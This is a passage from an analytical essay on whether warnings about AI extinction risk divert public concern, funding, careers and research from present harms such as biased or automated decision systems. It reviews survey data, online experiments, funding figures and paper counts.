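Much of the positive evidence comes from a single 2023 essay by Erich Grunewald, which compares indicators such as web searches and donations. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it to claim that concern about extinction may amplify other concerns, that policymakers are not ignoring present harm, and that interest in AI ethics has held up. If the essay is wrong, all three claims are weaker. Swoboda's co-author Uuk works for the organisation behind the pause letter, which is a reason to want evidence from another source. His affiliation doesn't make the reasoning wrong, however, and his six co-authors work at universities and academies.

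Better indicators of attention to misinformation, privacy and bias would not show whether researchers who study bias have stopped asking if an agency should automate a decision at all. The paper neither refutes nor confirms the distraction argument as it applies to research questions.

### Whose definition of safety?

Some people on both sides tried to end the dispute by redefining "AI safety". In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. MINT Lab's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes it as an argument against a narrowly technical approach. Lazar and Nelson wanted researchers to take a "sociotechnical" approach, studying AI together with the people and institutions around it. They argued that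 people use unchecked technology to gain power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, so AI safety has to include protecting both. That November Lazar helped bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability for a two-day workshop at Stanford (Stanford HAI, 2024).

People objected to widening the term "AI safety" for opposite reasons. A critic in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* thought the wider definition confused the survival of civilization with who appears in generated pictures, and helped diversity activists. US Vice President Kamala Harris described AI safety as also covering harm to individuals and communities. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, then warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that including present harms in "safe AI" might narrow the solutions people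 consider.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence of the wide meaning. They point out that safety researchers often depart from it in practice, and they also ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They choose the wide one because it lets people judge each project on its merits.

A hypothetical foundation can fund one AI safety project. One applicant wants to design an appeals process for people whose benefits were cut by software. Another wants to detect models that deceive their overseers. If "safety" means preventing future catastrophe, the first applicant must explain how her appeals process would help prevent one. She might argue, as Critch and Krueger did about fairness, that small failures of accountability could one day become enormous. But that argument leaves out the good her project would do for the people who would get their benefits back. The foundation will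 probably judge her a weak researcher on catastrophe, without comparing how much harm the two projects would prevent.

Under the wide definition, she can argue for her project directly. She may still lose if the foundation multiplies a small chance of extinction by eight billion people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would let her compete and join the political discussions in which they want researchers on both kinds of harm to have a voice, but it doesn't determine how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely vast one.

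Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define the whole field by harm, which fits poorly with the question of whether to delegate decisions at all. The sixteen-year-old barred from driving by an accurate risk score can complain that nobody with authority chose the rule, even if it makes everyone safer, including her. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that they count distortions of democracy and the concentration of power as harms. Her complaint would then belong to AI safety too, but a researcher who took it up would need a court or a legislature more than a better model.

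## Tests of whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 both critics and defenders of extinction warnings made confident claims about how the warnings affected concern about present harms, but almost nobody checked these claims. Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and considered himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, complained about this late that year in the essay that Swoboda and colleagues later relied on, and then collected what data he could find.

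### Grunewald's indicators

Grunewald reasoned that if the warnings distracted people, AI ethics should have done worse after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. It mostly hadn't. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Critics such as Emily Bender seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the weeks of heavy extinction coverage than before.

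At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, though he thought an international meeting would naturally concentrate on global dangers.

These trends cannot establish cause, because ChatGPT was raising interest in AI ethics at the same time. Giving by a foundation already committed to AI ethics is also a poor test of whether the field lost money, because such a foundation is among the donors least likely to switch to AI safety.

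For Google searches, Grunewald tried to separate the effect of the warnings from the general excitement. He assumed that interest in AI as a whole (*A*) affects both interest in existential risk (*X*) and interest in some present harm or its critics (*Y*), and that nothing else moves *X* and *Y* together. In its simplest form, this means estimating *b* in

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *X* + *c* × *A* + *u*,

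where *u* stands for everything else that affects *Y*. Some of his results follow, in standard deviations. A rise of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to roughly the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Change in searches after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
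| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

Searches for copyright and for AI ethics both rose a lot, yet the model implies that both would have risen more if people had been less interested in extinction. Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his reassuring results, but his interval for AI ethics also excludes zero.

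He admitted that the model's assumptions were false. GPT-4, for example, came out in the same month as the pause letter and may have prompted searches for both extinction and copyright, to a degree that general searches for AI don't capture. It is also unclear what a search for Bender measures. Someone who looks her up after reading her reply to the pause letter is interested in the dispute and may not have thought about benefits software.

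By the end, Grunewald doubted that the question was important, because he expected people who agreed about the size of the risks to stop arguing about distraction. That seems too quick, since two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could still disagree about whether a warning makes its readers care less about wrongful debts, which an experiment can test directly.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

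*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four main groups. Three read five headlines with opening paragraphs, which presented AI as an existential threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits, depending on the group. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

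Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question mixed probability with seriousness, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

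The extinction headlines did increase fear of existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised the capability rating for such risks by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
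| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The intervals are calculated from the effects and unadjusted *p*-values that Hoes and Gilardi published. If an effect *b* lies *z* standard errors from zero, its interval is *b* ± 1.96 × |*b*| / *z*. Where the published *p*-value rounds to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding. The adjusted *p*-values correct for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

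If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, the effects in this table should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. This result falls just short of statistical significance after adjustment. That alone is a poor reason to ignore it, but the drop also did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The simple average of the two results is about −0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05. This average is only a rough guide, because participants rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June, but it suggests that any drop was small, probably less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

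The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps the ten-point scale had too little room at the top to show the difference, or people found it hard to take the catastrophe literally.

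In June, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating by 0.25 points for existential risks and 0.12 for present harms, which slightly narrowed the lead of present harms, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This doesn't matter for a newspaper reader, who can worry more about both, but it could matter in a legislature that is short of time.

### Replies and limits

The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't show what happens when an editor runs an extinction story instead of another story, such as a report on benefits software. Many people in the control group had also presumably seen extinction warnings during 2023, and five more headlines may have little effect on people who have already had a year of them. Ratings collected in the same survey can't show the effect of several more years of warnings.

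The result counts against the contrast effect between extinction and present harms that Jecker and colleagues described. At least among casual readers, that effect is small or absent. The result does not refute the argument from Richards and colleagues about scarce time and attention, which concerns legislators and academics. Hoes and Gilardi did not study either group, or funders or editors. A researcher could be as troubled by wrongful debts as ever and still write her next paper on something else, and only a count of papers would reveal that change of topic.

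Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *Against Predictive Optimization*, said in response to the study that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the study came out. He distinguished distraction of individuals from distraction in policy, where groups of advocates compete for influence. He thought events had not supported the policy version either, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is notable because he researches present harms himself, but it is one person's reading of recent politics.

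*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms. It leaves open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented harms. As of October 2026, nobody else appears to have published a replication of the experiments.

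### What the public worries about

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent again in June 2026. If extinction warnings had displaced concern about present harms, surveys should show it by now. But this series can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, because both arrived around the time of the increase.

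Many Americans worry about what AI will do to jobs and privacy. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* reports that in June 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. If something has drawn public attention away from bail scores and benefits software, chatbots seem a more likely cause than killer robots.

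*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. But people can agree that something should be "a global priority" without having to say what should get less priority as a result.

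Some campaigners doubt that these warnings hold the public's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and do not see how the risk relates to their own lives. If they are right, the warnings are unlikely to have displaced much public concern about present harms, although they may still have influenced ministers and donors.

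### What AI researchers worry about

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Of the 3,718 who answered this question, only 3.4 per cent gave an answer the team classed as existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

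O'Donovan and colleagues present the finding that 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as a reason for AI safety to focus less on speculative risks. However, in the same table, 4.5 per cent named bias and 4.0 per cent named privacy, so by that standard researchers hardly worry about AI ethics either. A further 4.0 per cent named alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this group was larger than the one naming existential risk.

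Concerns about delegation were even rarer. Responsibility accounted for 3.0 per cent, and a lack of human oversight in decisions for 1.9 per cent. One respondent in the second group feared "widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement", a fear similar to Weizenbaum's in 1976.

AI researchers give very different answers when the question changes. The 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked 2,778 researchers to estimate probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. These results are compatible with the 3.4 per cent, because a researcher can give extinction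 a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation as her main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had not drawn respondents from the main AI ethics conferences.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Discrimination was not in the top five. The ranking includes concerns from both camps, but the scale rates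 harms by their size. The top rating, "catastrophic", requires something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to a civilisation's institutions. Robodebt, which led to A$746 million in refunds, would have counted only as "severe".

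## Funding and careers, 2015 to 2026

Funding for AI safety could displace work on present harms without changing anyone's opinions. Donors might give AI safety organizations money they would otherwise have given to AI ethics, or those organizations might hire people who would otherwise have worked on AI ethics.

### Who paid for AI safety

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, the year of its open letter. That July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. The largest award, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Several teams studied how machines could learn what people want, and one at Yudkowsky's institute worked on superintelligence. At this stage, some safety money also funded work on ethics. The grants supported research on systems that explain their decisions, AI's economic effects, and human control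 of weapons, as well as Paula Boddington's project on codes of ethics.

Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the same institute $1 million. They are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is by far the largest funder of AI safety. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to its *OpenAI general support*, Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which put its director on OpenAI's board, rather than from the money.

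Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a likely total of over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 the fund committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

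Critics usually cite a smaller number. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write in AlgorithmWatch's position paper that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to safety research "focused on alignment", and they treat this as evidence that resources are moving away from present harms. They took the figure from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post that adds up Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2024. The post defines AI safety as work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness and privacy, but its total covers much more than alignment, including grants to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and to training programmes for new researchers.

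The $336 million total is probably too low. Coefficient says it committed half that amount in 2024 alone. The forum post relied on the fund's public database. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* warns that the database gives "an increasingly inaccurate picture" and generally omits money that the fund directs for other donors. So Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe the money too narrowly, and they weaken their own case by understating the amount.

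The FTX Future Fund, which drew on money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, by the forum post's estimate. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. If safety money draws people away from AI ethics, this sudden loss should have sent a few of them back. But ChatGPT came out the same month and changed prospects in both fields, so the effect of the lost funding is hard to isolate.

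In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. Its charitable arm paid out only about $7.6 million for all purposes in 2024, including $950,000 to Berkeley for this research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, communities and safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million to distribute once OpenAI added $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

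The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses. For example, it puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, but the fund reports $351 million. The totals also count some money twice because funders give to one another.

### Who paid for work on present harms

There seems to be no similar list for AI ethics. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 Ford and MacArthur joined eight others in a coalition called Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years. European groups have much less funding available. *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026), from the European AI & Society Fund, reports €2.4 million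 in new grants for 2025 and a record 325 proposals. By comparison, Coefficient gave one safety organisation in California, Redwood Research, more than $70 million for two years.

| Source of money | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Commitments to technical safety, security and recruitment, some spread over several years |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Alignment research in several disciplines, from governments, companies and charities |
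| US National Science Foundation, safety programme | $20 million for 2023 and 2024 | Technical research on safe machine learning; $5 million came from Open Philanthropy |
| US National Science Foundation, fairness programme | Up to $20 million from 2019 | Research on fairness in AI; Amazon promised half |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
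| European AI & Society Fund | €2.4 million in 2025 | New grants to public-interest groups in Europe |

Coefficient alone will commit about ten times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. The gap in money for research on automated decisions could be wider, because Humanity AI also funds education and the arts. But the gap in work done is probably narrower than the gap in grants, because these totals omit university salaries. A law professor who studies benefit appeals is paid by her university, whereas an independent safety organisation depends on donors for nearly everything. The totals also omit safety teams inside AI companies. The forum post estimated that four companies spent $32 million a year on such teams (range $19 million to $54 million), before most of the recent growth.

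The two American science programmes are a fairer comparison because the same agency ran both. They were the same size, and each had a private partner with an interest in the subject. The safety programme took $15 million of public money over two years. That is $7.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of a computer-science budget of about $1 billion. Even if every dollar had been taken from fairness research, which is unlikely, the loss would have been small.

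### What the donors would otherwise have funded

A shift in the share of funding towards AI safety does not necessarily mean that work on the ethics of delegating decisions lost money. If Tuna and Moskovitz had never worried about AI, they would have had several hundred million dollars more for other causes, but they would probably have spent it on bed nets rather than on a better appeals process for someone like Dana. Of the more than $4 billion they have given away, the largest share went to global health, including malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. Their grantmaker looks for problems that are large, neglected and solvable, and it compares AI safety with those programmes.

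The funders might have opposed some of what AI ethics advocates want. Berger and Oehlsen, who were running the fund at the time, set out its priorities in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* and wrote that they "often feel that proposed regulation targeting smaller-scale harms is overly restrictive". Critics are entitled to object to this, but the objection is different from the argument that extinction risk distracts donors from smaller harms. A donor who doubts that rules on those harms are worthwhile has weighed the harms and disagrees with the critics about the remedy.

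Coefficient has also begun to fund some work on other kinds of harm. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That is at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, and the call comes from its separate interest in global health.

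A real trade-off is more likely at the OpenAI Foundation, which funds several aims from a single budget, including jobs, young users and the safety of models. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations. The funder bulletin forecasts that it will spend $250 million on safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025. A grant for research on loss of control could have gone instead to a group that helps workers challenge automated dismissals. It might not have, though, since a company's foundation may prefer not to fund challenges to the company's customers.

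### From money to research topics

Donors can also change a field by deciding which questions look respectable to new researchers. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community forms its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

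A student might read about AI risk on a forum and ask a careers charity what to do about it. Forecasts persuade her that there isn't much time. She then writes a paper on a problem that the forum's members take seriously, perhaps for a prize, and the paper helps her win a grant. At each step somebody with a similar view of the problem has judged her work, though nobody has told her what to study.

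Coefficient funds 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, and sends readers of its own announcements to that charity's job board. It recently gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, partly to measure how fast AI is advancing, and it cites faster progress as a reason to give more. The FTX Future Fund put $250,000 into a survey of AI researchers' expectations. This funding doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and other people can check Epoch's data. But Coefficient has good reason to want outside checks, because it bases its budget on evidence it pays for.

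Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who did change topic. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a neural network, became so popular that some academics who studied language processing moved into it, largely because students wanted supervisors for it. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained the attraction by saying that funders need people to give grants to and that "There is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought the enthusiasm was misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, so it is at least willing to pay for criticism of itself. It once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk.

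Ahmed and colleagues describe well how the AI safety community reproduces itself. They acknowledge that they did not examine AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual. Most academic fields have conferences, prizes, favoured questions and senior people who decide what counts as good work. Ahmed and colleagues also did not measure what anyone would have studied without the money. The interpretability example has the same limit, since the people who moved had been studying language models, not discrimination or appeals.

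### The case for paying for recruitment

The funders openly want to change people's careers. Asya Bergal, who works on recruitment and training at Coefficient, reports that her team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Her basic argument is that if you spend some time persuading an equally talented friend to join you for the rest of her career, you nearly double what you will achieve. She adds that this works only if such people are reasonably easy to persuade, and she offers a survey as evidence that they are.

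In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent included among their top four influences a programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The survey reached only people who had joined the field or come close to joining it, so it left out those who attended the same university groups and went into other work. An influence that people remember as important may also only have brought forward a decision they would have made anyway.

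A few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* allows for the fact that some of them may have joined the field without the courses. It estimates that if the courses made each of them only 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot added the equivalent of about 100 careers.

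This reasoning also gives a rough way to estimate what AI ethics lost. Let *N* be the number of people who took the courses and entered AI safety, *c* the increase in each person's chance of entering it because of the courses, and *e* the share of those extra recruits who would otherwise have worked on AI ethics. The loss to AI ethics is

*N* × *c* × *e*.

With *N* at 1,000 and *c* at 0.1, AI ethics lost ten people if *e* is 0.1 and 50 if *e* is 0.5. A loss of 50 would be noticeable in a small field. The value of *e* is unknown because Bergal's published results list the influences on people's careers but not the careers they gave up.

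Bergal's post includes eight short life stories that hint at what people did before they turned to AI safety. All eight came across effective altruism or worries about AI at school, in their late teens or soon after starting university. One had moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI. Others had backgrounds in cognitive science, web development or acting. None seems to have left AI ethics, but the sample is tiny and Bergal chose the stories to show that recruitment works.

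Still, the stories suggest looking at how students are recruited. If AI safety recruits people at 19, before they have chosen a field, it does not need to draw researchers away from AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethical consequences of technology and joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A different group on the same campus might have had her read Citron on benefits software. AI ethics would have lost her, but she would not appear in any count of researchers who switched fields.

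80,000 Hours concedes that recruiters may steer people into work that does less good than their other options, though its writers think this is rare. They may be right about most recruits, many of whom would probably have joined software companies. But they judge whether work does good by their own ranking of problems, so they count it as a gain when a student who would have reformed benefits software moves to alignment, which the critics would count as a loss.

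Students are likely to face growing pressure to choose AI safety. Coefficient reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, twice as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025. A European group with a share of €2.4 million can't match those salaries, even to recruit a graduate who slightly prefers its subject.

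### Company money in AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics also depend on funders with interests of their own. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the way large technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies once did. Tobacco companies paid for research to improve their image, influence which questions scientists asked, and find academics who would speak up for them. The Abdallas argued that technology companies were in a position to do the same.

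Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer-science faculty at four leading universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known, more than half had received money from large technology companies. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs at such companies and funding from them during graduate school, nearly all had some tie to the industry.

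These counts measure how common the ties are, not how they affected the research. The four universities studied are rich and have close links to industry, so they are hardly typical, and many academics do not disclose who pays them. An internship 15 years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant. The study also left out law and philosophy departments, where people are more likely to ask whether to delegate a decision at all.

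Even so, company money could explain a shift that proponents of the distraction argument attribute to AI safety, from asking whether to automate a decision to asking how to automate it well. A company that sells hiring software can accept research that makes its software fairer, and may even use the results. It has less reason to welcome the conclusion that nobody should buy the software. If companies pay for much of the work on AI ethics, that work would probably shift in this way even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Amazon's half of the fairness programme is an obvious case to examine, though the National Science Foundation, not Amazon, chose the projects.

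AI safety has a similar problem on a larger scale. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. By then, he and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle to direct any large return to charity and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. This addresses the concern about personal enrichment, but they still have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next surge of safety money to two AI companies' stock-market listings. AI safety may soon depend on those companies' share prices for much of its income, even though it hopes to restrain them.

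### The price of changing topic

Economists have studied how much money it takes to move a scientist from one topic to another, though not in AI. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The agency lets scientists propose their own topics but sometimes also sets aside money for subjects it chooses. Myers compared those subjects with each scientist's earlier work and found that it took substantial funding to get a scientist to change direction even slightly.

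A simple model makes the result easier to apply. Suppose a researcher has a probability *q* of winning a grant that is worth *G* to her, and that moving to its topic costs her *k* for every unit of distance *d* from her present work. She has to learn new methods, meet new people and abandon half-finished papers. She applies when

*q* × *G* > *k* × *d*.

If a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of winning a $1 million grant, applying is worth $100,000 to her. If the new topic is close to her current one and switching costs her the equivalent of $40,000, she applies. If it is far away and switching costs $400,000, she would apply only if the grant exceeded $4 million.

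Someone who measures unfairness in machine learning could start testing models for dangerous capabilities without much retraining, because both jobs involve designing tests and running them on software. Someone who studies how people appeal against benefit decisions would need to retrain almost completely. Safety grants should therefore attract the technical side of AI ethics first, and few of the lawyers and social scientists who study responsibility for decisions and how people can contest them. This is nearly the opposite of what the most interesting form of the distraction argument implies, at least for established researchers.

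Coefficient recently made an initial grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project funds research in economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Both funders are spending heavily to bring in people from fields far from AI safety, but AI ethics doesn't seem to be one of their main priorities.

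Changing topic is probably easier in AI than in the medical research Myers studied, because a biologist may need a new laboratory while a computer scientist may need only a new dataset. The scientists in Myers's study also had a record of published work. A first-year student has no half-finished papers to abandon, so her *k* is close to zero. If safety money has displaced work on delegated decisions, it has most likely done so through students, and neither Myers's estimates nor Bergal's survey provides much information about them.

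### The grants cancelled in 2025

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began to cancel grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, giving work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on misinformation, as examples. Within weeks it had cancelled more than 1,000 grants, including some for research on bias in AI. In June a federal judge ordered the foundation and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, but students may have taken other jobs before the money returned.

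The cancelled grants are displacement in number, or at least a plain loss, because the government stopped paying for projects that people were already working on. By contrast, every estimate of how much AI ethics lost to AI safety depends on a guess about what donors or students would otherwise have done. The cancellations also complicate any later test, because they will be one cause if American research on bias shrinks after the spring of 2025. Anyone who wants to blame AI safety for such a decline will need to look at countries where governments did not cancel this work.

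The administration was cancelling diversity grants across medicine and education at the same time, in subjects where nobody had been arguing about superintelligence. This weakens, but does not rule out, the argument that the two causes are connected. On that argument, years of hearing that bias is a minor problem next to extinction had left the field with few defenders.

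## What researchers publish and with whom, 2020 to 2026

If safety grants and courses have drawn people away from work on delegated decisions, researchers should eventually publish less on that subject. Several teams have counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics, mostly at the large conferences where computer scientists publish much of their work. AI safety has overtaken AI ethics at those conferences under one definition of safety, but the two fields are about the same size under another.

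### Safety research up to 2023

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* to test the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of about 2,800 papers, requiring each to give safety as a reason for the work and to have results useful beyond a single application.

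They sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers about containing a malevolent superintelligence. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) put work explicitly about extinction at "a very small fraction" of the total. Roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk.

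This is good evidence that much of the research published as "safety" concerns systems already in use. It is weaker evidence against the critics, who object to the narrow kind of AI safety. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers about noisy data, and it could not find the forum posts in which people discuss superintelligence. The search also ended before the field's fastest growth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of these limits.

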